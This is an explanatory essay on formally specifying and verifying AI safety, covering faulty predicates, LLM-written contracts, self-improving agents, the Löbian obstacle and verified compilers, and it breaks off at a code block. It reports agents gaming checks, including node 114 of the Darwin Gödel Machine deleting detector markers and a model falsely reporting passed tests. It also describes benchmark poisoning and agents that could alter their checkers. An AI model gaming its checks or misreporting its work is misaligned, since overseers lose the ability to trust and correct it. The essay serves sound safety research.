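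Nobody can prove much about the result, because the verdict is a model's judgement. Model judges made mistakes even on the simple style rules that Canaverde and colleagues tested. Ammann objects that it is not entirely clear how a written constitution for AI affects what the system does. Compared with a conservative predicate, this method covers harms that nobody listed but gives no guarantee that it will catch any of them.

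### Specifying the whole system

Sometimes engineers can specify what a whole system must do even when they can't specify what one of its components must do. Nobody can write a formula for when a camera image shows a cyclist, so nobody can specify correct object detection. But a collision is a clearly defined physical event, so engineers can specify safety for the whole vehicle, as Dalrymple and colleagues note. The cameras, brakes and planning software together have to keep the vehicle from hitting anything, whichever component makes a mistake.

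Similarly, the email agent's owner could require that no payment to a new account leave a customer's balance until the customer has confirmed it with the supplier by telephone. The owner would then not need to define a harmless invoice. The rule covers the agent and the payment system together, and it stops the fraudulent invoice however the agent worded the email, because the loss has to pass through a point that the system controls. This approach wouldn't work for a customer who loses money by following the agent's investment advice, because that loss doesn't have to pass through such a point.

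### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of specifying safety by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The examples here are illustrations of their levels:

| Level | Specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | An agent with no safety rules |
| 1 | People judge the system by intuition | Reviewers rate a sample of replies |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language that an opaque AI system interprets | "No deceptive reasoning", as judged by a model |
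| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | No card numbers in emails; `dont-disturb` for files without a backup |
| 4 | Logical formulas with neural networks for some concepts | Staying 2 metres from anything labelled a pedestrian |
| 5 | Formal rules that AI assembles from parts people have audited | A traffic code that AI drafts in logic and engineers check piece by piece |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | "Never cause strict harm", with an agreed causal model, utilities and defaults |
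| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want in every context | None exists |

Most conservative predicates in use today belong at level 3. Specifying the whole system is a choice about what the rules cover, so it can be combined with any level from 3 upwards. Young's theorem, if it held, would rule out level 7 and any claim that a level 6 definition of harm was complete, but it would not affect the lower levels.

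The ranking assumes that each specification is correct, which is less likely for those near the top. A sound rule about card numbers protects people better than a comprehensive theory of harm with the wrong defaults. Dalrymple and colleagues reply to sceptics that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty is not unique to theirs. That is fair, but an error in a specification does more damage if people stop watching the system because of the resulting proof.

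Ammann, who defends formal guarantees, says they suit fields that science understands well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Ammann concedes that natural language is so open a domain that, for chatbots, "formally specifying safety seems intractable". Many systems have some outputs that suit formal guarantees and others that do not. The email agent's refund commands have a fixed format and a database to check them against, so they can satisfy a rule at level 3. The sentences it writes to explain a refund can mislead a customer in countless ways, so its owner has to rely on level 2 for those.

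## How can anyone tell that a formal predicate says what was meant?

A formal rule about refunds protects customers only if the formula matches what the company meant. A verifier can't check that, because it only compares the program with the formula. If the formula is wrong, the proof can still be correct, and people may trust the program more than they would without a proof. Dantas and colleagues call this the false-assurance problem.

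### What does it mean to sort a list?

Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list of numbers x into a new list y, and writes this postcondition:

> ∀i ∀j: i < j ⇒ y[i] ≤ y[j]

The formula means that the output is in order. An empty list satisfies it because there are no two items to compare. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list therefore satisfies the postcondition on every input, and a verifier will prove it correct. The developer needs another clause that relates the output to the input, such as "and y contains the same items as x".

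Even this leaves a gap if the developer is careless about "the same items". For the input [3, 1, 3], the output [1, 3] is in order and contains every number that the input contains. The clause has to count how often each value v occurs:

> ∀v: count(v, y) = count(v, x)

Now [1, 3, 3] is the only output that passes. The specification is complete for plain numbers, but it may not be for customer records sorted by surname. Two customers called Silva can appear in either order, and only the person who asked for the program knows whether that matters.

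### Typical faults

"The output is in order" is missing a clause. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a less obvious example from Verus, a tool that proves programs written in Rust correct. A language model wrote the contract for a function that had to return the shortest list in a collection. The contract required the result to have the minimum length but didn't require it to belong to the collection. If the collection contains [1, 2] and [3], the contract permits [9]. The function itself was correct, so Verus accepted it. But a later version that returned [9] would also pass, which matters if the contract is supposed to constrain every future version.

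A rule is vacuously true when its precondition never holds. Suppose a refund rule applies only to orders whose currency is "Euro", but the company's database stores "EUR". The rule never applies, so the agent can't violate it, and the log shows perfect compliance.

Contradictory requirements, by contrast, cause correct outputs to fail. If the developer requires the sorted list to be strictly increasing and to contain the same items as the input, no output can pass for the input [2, 2]. Such failures make the fault easier to notice, but it may still stay hidden for months if nobody tests a list with duplicates.

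A predicate can also have the wrong scope. The email agent's authentication rule was that a customer's record stays closed until that customer has proved their identity. A hasty translation might be:

> G (access(c) → ∃d: O auth(d))

This permits the agent to open c's record once any customer d has proved their identity, so Ana's password unlocks Ben's record.

Contracts that constrain nothing seem to be rare. Wang and colleagues examined 7,081 programs that Verus had accepted, each with a model-written contract. Only 104 contracts had a precondition that was always false or a postcondition that was always true. Many more constrained the output, but not in quite the right way.

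### How well do language models translate requirements?

Most people who know what a company's rules should be can't write them in logic, so a language model is an obvious choice to translate them. Dantas and colleagues regard specification as the bottleneck for safe agents, and they point to one benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations were semantically correct.

In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) had models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal language for specifying a problem's objects, initial state and goal. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 24.8% right without any examples. The best result, 34.2%, came from Google's Gemma 2 27B after fine-tuning on the task.

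Far more translations were valid than correct. A planner could solve 94.4% of the problems GPT-4o wrote, so a developer who checked only that a solution existed would have accepted nearly all of them. Some of the errors were less serious than they sound. The models kept declaring types for objects, even though two of the three planning domains didn't use types, and accuracy rose sharply when the researchers ignored them.

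Newer models score far higher than this. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested models on 60 Planetarium problems without examples. GPT-5.5 translated 93.2% correctly at the first attempt and Claude Opus 4.7 translated 96.7%, which rose to 100% after feedback. The much smaller GPT-4.1 mini translated only 18.3% correctly, so a developer who picks a cheap model may still get results like those of 2024.

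The benchmark is also easier than real policy work. Its problems involve stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting tiles, and Zuo and colleagues generated the descriptions from templates. In a version of PDDL with durations and quantities, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 matched the reference exactly in 7–25% of cases. A correct translation can differ from the reference in form, so the exact-match rate shows little about how many translations were wrong.

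Another problem is that some real requests have no translation. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals for testing video games and similar tasks from employees of their company. People with no experience of PDDL wrote more than half of the goals, and 45 of the 90 could not be expressed with the vocabulary available. Six models from 2025 responded correctly to 92–96% of the goals, but every model produced a formal goal for at least two of the 45 that could not be expressed.

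This error is worse than a syntax error because the user receives a valid formula and has no reason to doubt it. It was common until the researchers changed the prompt to list reasons a goal might be inexpressible. A model that has to formalize "never harm a customer" could easily make the same mistake.

### Can models write contracts for programs?

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to writing predicates for a gate. Agents wrote a contract, consisting of a precondition and a postcondition, for each of 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. A contract counted as correct only if it gave the right verdict on every test. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open-weight models succeeded on 21.5–25.5%, partly because many of their contracts did not compile.

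Writing the contract was often harder than writing the program. The researchers looked at 187 problems where each input had a single correct answer and GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty contract. It wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them. A program needs only one method that works, while a contract has to describe which inputs are valid and which answers are right.

All of these agents have newer successors, and Planetarium shows how fast such scores can rise, so the figures probably understate what the best models can do now. This is even more true of Wang and colleagues' results, which come from older models such as GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 4. Of the 7,081 results that Verus accepted, only 42.3% passed all of the team's further checks on the contract's meaning. The others were not all wrong, since over half of them failed only because an attempted proof did not succeed, which can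 happen even when the statement is true.

These scores measure a different task from scores for proving programs correct. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the strongest single model solved about 89% of DafnyBench, where the model only adds annotations to a program whose specification is given.

### When agents find the gap

A small gap between a predicate and what was meant becomes a serious problem when a capable system searches for outputs that pass. Banerjee and colleagues guarded against one such trick, in which an agent changes a variable's starting value to get a program verified. Suppose a loop starts at i = 0 and runs while i is less than n. If the agent makes it start at i = n, the loop never runs, and a claim about what happens inside it becomes trivial to prove.

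Agents that delete failing tests exploit a similar gap. "Every test passes" is true of a project with no tests, just as "every item is in order" is true of an empty list. Both predicates can be satisfied by changing the thing they describe, so the postcondition has to refer to the original tests, just as a postcondition for sorting has to refer to the original list.

Rewarding a system for satisfying specifications it writes itself also favors weak specifications, because a looser contract is easier to prove. Wang and colleagues tested two systems that use GPT-4o to write contracts and proofs together. Verus accepted 77.0% of the results from an adapted version of AutoVerus and 73.4% of those from StarVerus. But 12.6% of AutoVerus's contracts had a postcondition that was true of every possible output, compared with 0.4% of StarVerus's. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o was cheating, but a self-improving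 system that kept whichever version verified more often would have kept AutoVerus, which wrote more of these empty contracts. *SpecRL* (2026) describes a way to counter this by rewarding a model during training for specifications that reject wrong outputs.

### Testing a specification with examples

Every method of validating a predicate compares it with something else that expresses the intention, because no tool can compare it with the intention itself. The most direct method is to collect examples whose correct verdicts are known and check whether the predicate gives the same verdicts.

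Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a program that searches a sorted list for a number and returns its first position, counting from zero, or −1 if the number is absent. The following examples use the list L = [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], and each exposes a different faulty contract.

| Example | Right verdict | Contract that gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Input L | Valid input | Requires each number to be greater than the last |
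| Input [3, 2, 3] | Invalid input | Checks the list's length but not its order |
| Searching L for 24 returns −1 | Correct output | Allows only positions where the number occurs |
| Searching L for 20 returns 3 | Wrong output | Accepts any position of the number, not just the first |

Good examples are hard to invent, so the researchers took some from Codeforces "hacks", inputs that contestants write to break each other's programs. Examples that a contract should reject were essential. Without them, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 77% instead of 58%.

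A program can also generate examples in bulk by trying boundary values and altering correct outputs. Wang and colleagues used a language model and some simple rules to propose examples, then checked each label before using it. They could prove that only 63.2% of the contracts that passed every example were equivalent to the reference contract.

To find out what the examples missed, the researchers made 943 altered contracts, each stricter or looser than the original in a known way. The examples detected 81.8% of the alterations. One undetected alteration removed the condition N > 0, which allowed inputs with N = 0. Every invalid input in the collection broke some other condition, so the altered contract still rejected them all.

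The examples caught none of the 72 postconditions that had become too strict, because every correct output came from running a single reference program. Suppose any position of the number 20 is an acceptable answer, but the reference program returns the first. A postcondition that requires the first position will agree with every example but wrongly reject a program that returns the last.

### Breaking the program on purpose

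Another method uses a tool to make a small change to a working program, such as replacing "less than" with "at most" or deleting a line, and then checks whether the broken program still satisfies the specification. If it does, the specification is probably missing a clause. For example, a sorting program that drops duplicates would satisfy the careless version of "the same items", which would reveal the mistake.

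Agarwal and colleagues also used programs with mistakes that people had made by accident. When a hack made a contestant's program give a wrong answer, the postcondition had to reject that answer. These mistakes are more varied than those a tool would produce by swapping symbols.

This method finds specifications that are too loose, but not those that are too strict. It can also raise false alarms, since some changes to a program make no difference to its results. It assumes that the original program does what people want. If the refund program has always ignored gift cards and the specification does too, breaking the program in other ways will not reveal the omission.

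### Translating the formula back

An owner who doesn't know logic can check a formula by having someone translate it back into plain language. The translator should see only the formula, not the original request. The owner then compares the translation with what they wanted. The faulty authentication rule would come back as "the agent may open any customer's record once some customer has proved their identity", which most owners would reject immediately.

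The translation can hide a fault if the translator guesses the formula's purpose. Someone who sees a function called `sort` may write "returns the list in order" without noticing that the formula allows the function to return an empty list. Replacing meaningful names with neutral ones reduces this risk. The owner can also overlook a missing clause, because omissions are harder to notice than errors.

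Having a language model make the comparison saves time but loses much of the benefit. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own contracts, it approved 49 of 191 that failed at least one test. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 verdicts from a model that compared formal problems with their descriptions, and agreed with only 13. Both experiments required the same judgement about whether two texts mean the same thing, though neither tested translation back into plain language. Rosa and colleagues suggest explaining the formal version to the user and revising it in conversation, so that the decision stays with the person who knows what was meant.

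### Comparing independent versions

Two people, or two models, can formalize the same requirement without seeing each other's work. If their postconditions are Q₁ and Q₂, a prover then tries to show that each implies the other:

> Q₁ ⇒ Q₂ and Q₂ ⇒ Q₁

Two postconditions, Q₁ and Q₂, are equivalent if each implies the other. If Q₁ implies Q₂ but not the reverse, Q₂ is looser and may lack a clause. The same test works for preconditions. Unlike a set of examples, a successful proof covers every input and output, but a failed attempt may mean only that the prover stopped without an answer.

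When two contracts disagree, something needs attention, but the disagreement doesn't show which contract is wrong. Wang and colleagues compared models' contracts with the reference contracts for 762 programming tasks, then reviewed 61 references that looked suspicious and found likely defects in 36. One reference lacked a guarantee, and 11 model-written results had failed the comparison with it. After the researchers restored the guarantee, 10 of the 11 matched. A benchmark can therefore penalize a model for writing a better contract than the reference. Because the researchers reviewed only suspicious references, the results don't mean that most references are faulty.

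Two versions can also agree and both be wrong. Suppose the company's policy is to answer complaints "within two days". Both authors formalize this as 48 hours, and the prover confirms that the formulas are equivalent, but the manager meant two working days. Versions from the same model, or from models with similar training, are especially likely to share such a misreading.

### Who should decide what the predicate requires?

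The engineer who writes the formula should not decide by default whether "two days" includes Sunday, because that is not a question about logic. For the complaints rule, the manager responsible for customer service can decide. A rule about salary data or about who may read a customer's record also affects people outside the company's management, and the law may already settle part of it. None of these people need to learn temporal logic. They can decide particular cases, such as a complaint that arrives on a Friday evening, and an engineer can turn their answers into examples that the formula must get right.

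The strongest argument for explicit predicates is that outsiders can check what the engineer did. A predicate is a fixed text that an auditor can read, run on last year's emails, and compare with the version in force a month ago. Nobody can do this with the standards a model learns in training, because they are spread across billions of weights. Wang and colleagues could find a missing guarantee, restore it, and measure the effect because the contract was written down.

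That benefit shrinks as specifications grow. Few people can read a page of nested quantifiers, and an auditor also has to examine the checkers and assumptions behind them. Simpler formulas are easier to get right as well as easier to read. On one problem, Agarwal and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote an elaborate postcondition that rejected valid answers, while Opus 4.6 succeeded with a simpler one.

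An audit also can't make people agree on what the rule should be. But an auditor who finds "two days" in the published policy and 48 hours in the formula can ask the company which it meant and check next month whether the formula has changed.

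## Do the guarantees survive when the system rewrites itself?

An auditor can compare this month's formula with last month's to see whether it has changed. But the system around the formula can change while the formula stays the same, and some of those changes threaten the guarantee more than others. Suppose the email agent's owner has put a sound checker between the agent and the mail server, with a fallback reply for when the agent's drafts fail the check.

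| What changes | What happens to the guarantee |
|---|---|
| Instructions or memory | It holds, because the checker still tests every email |
| Weights | It holds for the same reason |
| The agent's code | It holds unless the new code can send email by another route |
| The checker | It holds only if the new checker is also sound |
| The specification | The checker enforces the new predicates, which may be weaker |
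| The update procedure | It holds unless the new procedure can alter the checker or the specification |

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*. They separate what a system carries forward (its weights, memories, tools and computing environment) from the updater that proposes changes and the evaluator that selects among them. They observe that many current systems keep what they learn without changing how they update, so the first three rows cover most of what those systems do.

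### An induction over versions

In those three cases, the guarantee follows by mathematical induction. This method proves a statement for every version by proving it for version 0 and then showing that each version passes it on to the next. The statement here is:

> Iₜ: at version t, every output either passes the original checker or comes from the original fallback.

- **Base case.** I₀ is true because engineers built version 0 that way.
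- **Induction step.** Suppose Iₜ is true. An update can change the model, its instructions or its code, but it cannot reach the checker, the fallback or the route that outputs take. Therefore Iₜ₊₁ is also true.

So Iₜ is true for every t. If the checker is sound and the fallback satisfies the contract, then every output that any version delivers for a valid input satisfies the contract. SEVerA's guarantee survives retraining in the same way, but it needs a new proof whenever the agent's code changes. A checker on the final output needs no new proof, because its guarantee doesn't depend on that code.

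The induction step depends on what an update can modify. If an update can write to the checker's file, Iₜ no longer implies Iₜ₊₁, and a single bad version can permanently end the guarantee. For example, version 8 might replace the checker with a function that approves every output. Every later version would inherit that function, and the log would still show perfect compliance.

A checker that enforces rules on traces must also keep its record of the agent's past actions through every update, and the agent must not be able to alter that record. Suppose a rule forbids the agent to send anything after reading the salary file. If installing version 8 restarts the checker with an empty record, the agent can read the file as version 7 and email its contents as version 8, even though the checker's code hasn't changed.

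### The agent that removed the markers

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which coding agents edit their own code. The agents' tools and workflow change, but the language model stays fixed. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

In a separate experiment, the researchers used the system to fix a fault in the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its context grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and the tool's reply as plain text without calling anything. In one case, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. To detect this, the agent's code recorded markers whenever it used a tool, and a separate function searched the model's own text for them. A marker there meant that the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points,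 one for avoiding such imitations and one for using tools in every call to the model.

One agent, node 114, reached a perfect score after two modifications in its lineage. It had deleted the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The detector then had nothing to find, so the model could keep inventing results without being caught. Another agent, node 96, scored 1.67 without cheating, so anyone choosing by score alone would have picked node 114.

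The agent had not edited the detector, which the researchers had hidden from it. The original detector still checked every output, so the induction held, but soundness failed. The detector was reliable only if every real tool call left a marker, and the agent controlled the code that left the markers. Whatever a checker's soundness depends on needs as much protection as the checker itself. For example, an email agent with write access to the order database could make any refund pass the check by changing the recorded payment method.

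Zhang and colleagues report that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the checking functions, though they give no rates. They did not let agents change the procedure that selects which agents to modify further, mainly to save computation. They also suggest giving self-improving systems an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest and halt it.

### When the evaluator changes too

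*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, in which even the modification procedure can be edited. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* recounts an experiment in which researchers poisoned the benchmark that guided Hyperagents. Some tasks used websites with self-signed security certificates, which no recognized authority had vouched for. In response, the system added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further evolution on a clean benchmark.

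A fixed checker that rejected any code that turned off certificate checks would have blocked the usual forms of this fault in every generation. The instruction would have remained, but it would have done much less damage.

According to the survey, a change to the improvement procedure can invalidate earlier verification, so developers need to reassess their safeguards each time. The system may also rewrite the procedures for auditing and rollback. Even if rollback works, restoring a robot's software does not repair an object that the robot has damaged, as Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*. Likewise, restoring version 7 of the email agent does not recall the emails that version 8 sent.

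Gong and colleagues use the term "evaluator drift" for changes in the criteria for judging updates. If developers revise an evaluator using outputs that it previously selected, they can reinforce its blind spots. Suppose a classifier for misleading replies overlooks false delivery dates. If the developers label the replies that passed as honest and train the next classifier on them, it learns to accept false delivery dates. The predicate is still "the score is below 0.2", but more replies now satisfy it.

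There is little direct evidence on how often guarantees survive when a system rewrites itself. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement*, studies of systems that reuse a revised improvement procedure have focused more on capability gains than on whether constraints survive.

Some automatic changes to a specification are harmless. A gate could let the system replace the contract (Φ, Ψ) with a new contract (Φ′, Ψ′) whenever it supplies a proof that:

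> Φ ⇒ Φ′ and Ψ′ ⇒ Ψ

The new contract then covers every input that the old one covered and requires at least as much of each output. A contradictory Ψ′ would also pass this test, because a contradiction implies everything. The gate should therefore also require a proof that the fallback satisfies Ψ′. The system can only make the rules stricter, so a person has to loosen any rule that turns out to be too strict.

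### Gödel machines

A fixed checker cannot get faster or accept better kinds of evidence. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a theoretical system with no permanently fixed software. Its program p contains a problem solver and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe the hardware, the environment, p itself and a utility function u, which measures expected future success. The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof of what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

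> u(switch to the new program now) > u(leave p as it is)

Leaving p as it is includes continuing to search, so the right-hand side already accounts for every better rewrite that p might find later. A rewrite that passes is therefore the best available, relative to the axioms, the resources and the initial search method. The rewrite may replace any part of the system, including the proof searcher, and each version's only protection is the proof that its predecessor found.

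The target theorem is about expected utility, so it is weaker than a predicate that every output must satisfy. Suppose the designer gives zero utility to any future in which the machine breaks a safety rule. Keeping the current program p is certain to yield a utility of 0.5. Switching to a new program yields a utility of 1 with probability 0.99 and breaks a safety rule with probability 0.01. The expected utility of switching is 0.99, so the machine switches. To rule out violations, the designer would have to add the contract to the target theorem as a separate clause.

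The machine must also skip any change that it can't prove is an improvement because it lacks the axioms or the time. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much either if no proof exists. But engineers improve software every day by testing it, and Zhang and colleagues consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. For example, a new testing tool may help one coding agent and hinder another.

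Their Darwin Gödel Machine therefore replaces proof with benchmark results. It admits any new agent that compiles and can still edit code, and the benchmark score affects only how likely the system is to build on that agent. Its best SWE-bench agent descended from versions that had scored worse than their parents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that a score can be a poor predictor of how well an agent's descendants will perform. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), their system guides its search by a measure computed over clades, each made up of an agent and its descendants.

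The Statistical Gödel Machine, proposed in 2025, accepts a change only when a statistical test supports the improvement at a chosen confidence level. It divides a fixed error budget among all the rounds, which limits the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement but does not reduce it to zero.

### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

Proof-based self-improvement has a further difficulty, which more computing power would not remove. A system building a smarter successor cannot predict everything the successor will do, because if it could, it would already be as smart. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which announces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls this the Vingean principle. The system therefore has to reason in general terms, such as "my successor acts only on what it has proved safe, so whatever it does will be safe".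 In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a problem with this argument, which they named the Löbian obstacle after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

Let T be a formal theory, a set of axioms and rules of proof, that is strong enough for arithmetic. Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ", and let □φ be the statement inside T that T proves φ. Löb's theorem is:

> If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

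In words, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when T already proves φ. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ.
2. Add "φ is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ.
3. If T does not prove φ, adding "φ is false" to T causes no contradiction. The enlarged theory can follow this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
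4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is inconsistent. "φ is false" therefore contradicts T, which means that T proves φ.

Now suppose that a system X is considering a successor Y, and both use T. Y takes an action a only after finding a proof in T that a is safe. By reading Y's code, X can prove:

> Y takes a ⇒ □Safe(a)

To accept Y, X needs something slightly different:

> Y takes a ⇒ Safe(a)

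The missing step is □Safe(a) → Safe(a), for every action a that Y might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves this step only for actions it already proves safe. If T proved it for every action, T would also prove every action safe, including emailing the salary file to a stranger. Under the Vingean principle, X cannot examine Y's actions one at a time either. So X cannot justify Y merely by showing that Y relies on the same proof system, even if Y is an exact copy of X.

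*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) derives the obstacle for a design much like SEVerA's. An untrusted component suggests actions, and the agent takes a suggestion only if it comes with a proof that it is at least as good as a fallback. If the missing link were supplied within the same theory, the agent could prove the absurd result that every possible action is at least as good as its successor's fallback, which would make the fallback the worst policy available.

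Adding an axiom that whatever the successor proves is true makes the agent's theory inconsistent if the successor uses the same enlarged theory, because that theory then proves its own consistency. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an agent that must eventually press a button but may choose when. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will, so it can safely wait. Every version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

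They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't use this argument to justify waiting, so it presses the button. The obstacle therefore blocks some bad reasoning as well as some good rewrites. Limiting the length of proofs doesn't avoid the obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited time and memory.

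### Workarounds and what they cost

The simplest workaround gives each successor a weaker theory than its parent's. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ add axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can then justify a successor that uses T₆. After seven rewrites, the agent reaches T₀ and can justify no further successors. Starting with a higher number allows more rewrites, but still only finitely many, and each one weakens the agent's logic.

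A more promising method limits the kind of statement. Fallenstein and Soares describe an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is right about statements of this form:

> ∀k: ψ(k), where a program can decide ψ(k) for any given k

The numbers now go up, so the rewrites can continue indefinitely. The method applies directly to statements of a particular form, such as "for every time k, the AI has not destroyed the world by time k", provided a computer could in principle simulate the environment. Such statements are safety properties in the technical sense. "The button is eventually pressed" is a liveness property and lacks that form, so the method gives no direct way to trust a successor with it.

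*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a short proposal, also relies on failures that show up in finite time. A system X accepts a successor Y only if Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. X is built so that it can't lose in one step. If Peano arithmetic is sound, Y can't either, so X can't lose in two steps, and so on. X accepts a copy of itself because the required proof is trivial. But the conclusion that X never loses depends at every stage on the assumption that Peano arithmetic is sound, which a person has to supply from outside.

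Model polymorphism requires a proof that an action is safe for some number of further steps, but leaves that number unspecified in the proof system. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) extended a theorem prover called HOL to support this kind of reasoning. In Creighton's 2019 interview, *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, Ramana Kumar described an attempt to prove a theorem about several steps of self-reflection in a simulated toy world. The team built much of the infrastructure, but the proof itself was a massive undertaking. Applying the method to a real AI system would presumably be even harder.

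Another option is to give up certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. They study agents that choose whatever they would have wanted to commit to in advance, and prove that under certain assumptions these agents never strictly prefer to modify themselves. These assumptions are strong, and one amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good, which Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable". The result also preserves whatever goals the agent started with, including bad ones. Probabilistic reasoning does not guarantee that an agent avoids the procrastination paradox either, since Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic scheme had almost the same problem.

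### A proof checker outside the system

The obstacle arises because the system has to show that its own reasoning is sound. It doesn't have to if people already trust T and a small proof checker for T that the system cannot alter. Suppose version 7 proposes version 8 with a proof in T that version 8 satisfies the contract. The checker confirms the proof and admits version 8. Anyone who accepts T can conclude that every version admitted this way satisfies the contract, and T never has to prove anything about its own soundness.

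Finding a proof may take an enormous model, but checking one only requires confirming that each step follows a rule. The fixed proof checker that people must trust can therefore stay simple while the rest of the system grows.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies this idea to programs that modify the interpreter running them. A language model or a person proposes a change with a proof, and a small trusted kernel checks the proof. In the paper's example, a change may give meaning to programs that previously had none, but must not alter the results of any other program. One accepted change makes a number act as multiplication when it appears in the position of a function, so that `(2 3 4)` gives 24 while `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. The kernel rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no proof can show that it leaves existing programs' results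 unchanged.

In Amin's system even the policy can change, but only through a second gate one level up, which has its own policy. A related program, *climber*, lets a system add axioms to its own logic if each addition comes with a proof of soundness written in a separate, fixed language. The logic can grow much stronger this way, but it always remains weaker than the language used for the proofs, because by Gödel's theorem a consistent language cannot prove the soundness of a logic as strong as itself.

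A fixed checker therefore restricts a self-improving system, but the restriction may not matter much in practice because standard set theory is strong enough for nearly all of mathematics. The more serious worry is that the checker may not be outside the system's reach. Fallenstein and Soares stress that an AI system is part of the world it acts on. A checker is a file on a computer, and an agent that finds a flaw in the operating system, or persuades an administrator to grant it access, may be able to change that file.

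### A compiler that compiles itself

Compilers, which translate source code into machine code, have been used to improve themselves for decades. A verified compiler C comes with a proof that its translations never change what a program does:

> ∀P: behaviour(C(P)) = behaviour(P)

A compiler is a program, so P can be the compiler's own source code. The theorem then guarantees that the compiled compiler behaves as its source code specifies, so it is correct too. By induction, the same is true after any number of rounds. No Löbian obstacle arises, because people prove one theorem about the compiler in a fixed proof assistant, and the compiler never reasons about itself. CakeML, a verified compiler for a language of the same name, has compiled itself this way. CompCert, the best-known verified compiler, cannot compile itself because it compiles C but is written in another language.

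This kind of self-improvement soon stops. If a compiler always produces the same machine code from the same source, its first self-compiled version may run faster, but that version will compile the same source into an exact copy of itself. A compiler that searches for the best translation within a time limit could keep improving, because a faster version can examine more candidates. Researchers in formal verification have proposed building a verified compiler that does this on a large scale, as a test case for safe self-improvement.

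Such a search needs a looser specification that accepts any correct translation, but the choice among translations can leak secrets. On a server that many customers share, the compiler's choice between two correct translations of Ana's program could depend on Ben's confidential code, much as the email agent's meeting time depended on the director's salary. The compiler's running time could also reveal something about Ben's code. One remedy is to require each version to use a single fixed rule for choosing between translations, which must not depend on anything secret. The search can then choose the rule but cannot vary it between customers.

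A sabotaged first version would defeat the whole scheme. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserts a backdoor whenever it compiles a particular program, and copies this sabotage into any new compiler it compiles. The saboteur can then restore the compiler's original source code, and every later version will inherit the sabotage even though it appears in no source code. This breaks the base case of the induction, because the compiler people run doesn't match its source. A proof about the source code would miss the mismatch, so the proof must also cover the first compiler's machine code.

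Compilers are also unusually easy to specify. A new compiler should produce programs that behave exactly as their source code requires, and engineers can write this requirement as a formula. A developer retrains the email agent to change its behaviour, so no formula of that kind can serve as its specification.

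## Can any checker pass all safe systems and no unsafe ones?

A verified compiler comes with a proof, but a new version of an AI agent usually doesn't. Suppose version 8 of the email agent arrives as code that could send email by a new route. A gate would have to determine from the code whether version 8 satisfies its contract on every input. An ideal gate would be sound and complete, so it would pass every version that satisfies the contract and reject all the others. For almost any contract about what a program does, such a gate is mathematically impossible, even with unlimited time.

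This limit applies to judging a program before it runs. It doesn't affect a checker that tests each email as the agent sends it, because that checker only has to judge one finished text.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936, the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose there were such a program, called `stops(p, x)`. A programmer could use it to write:

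```python
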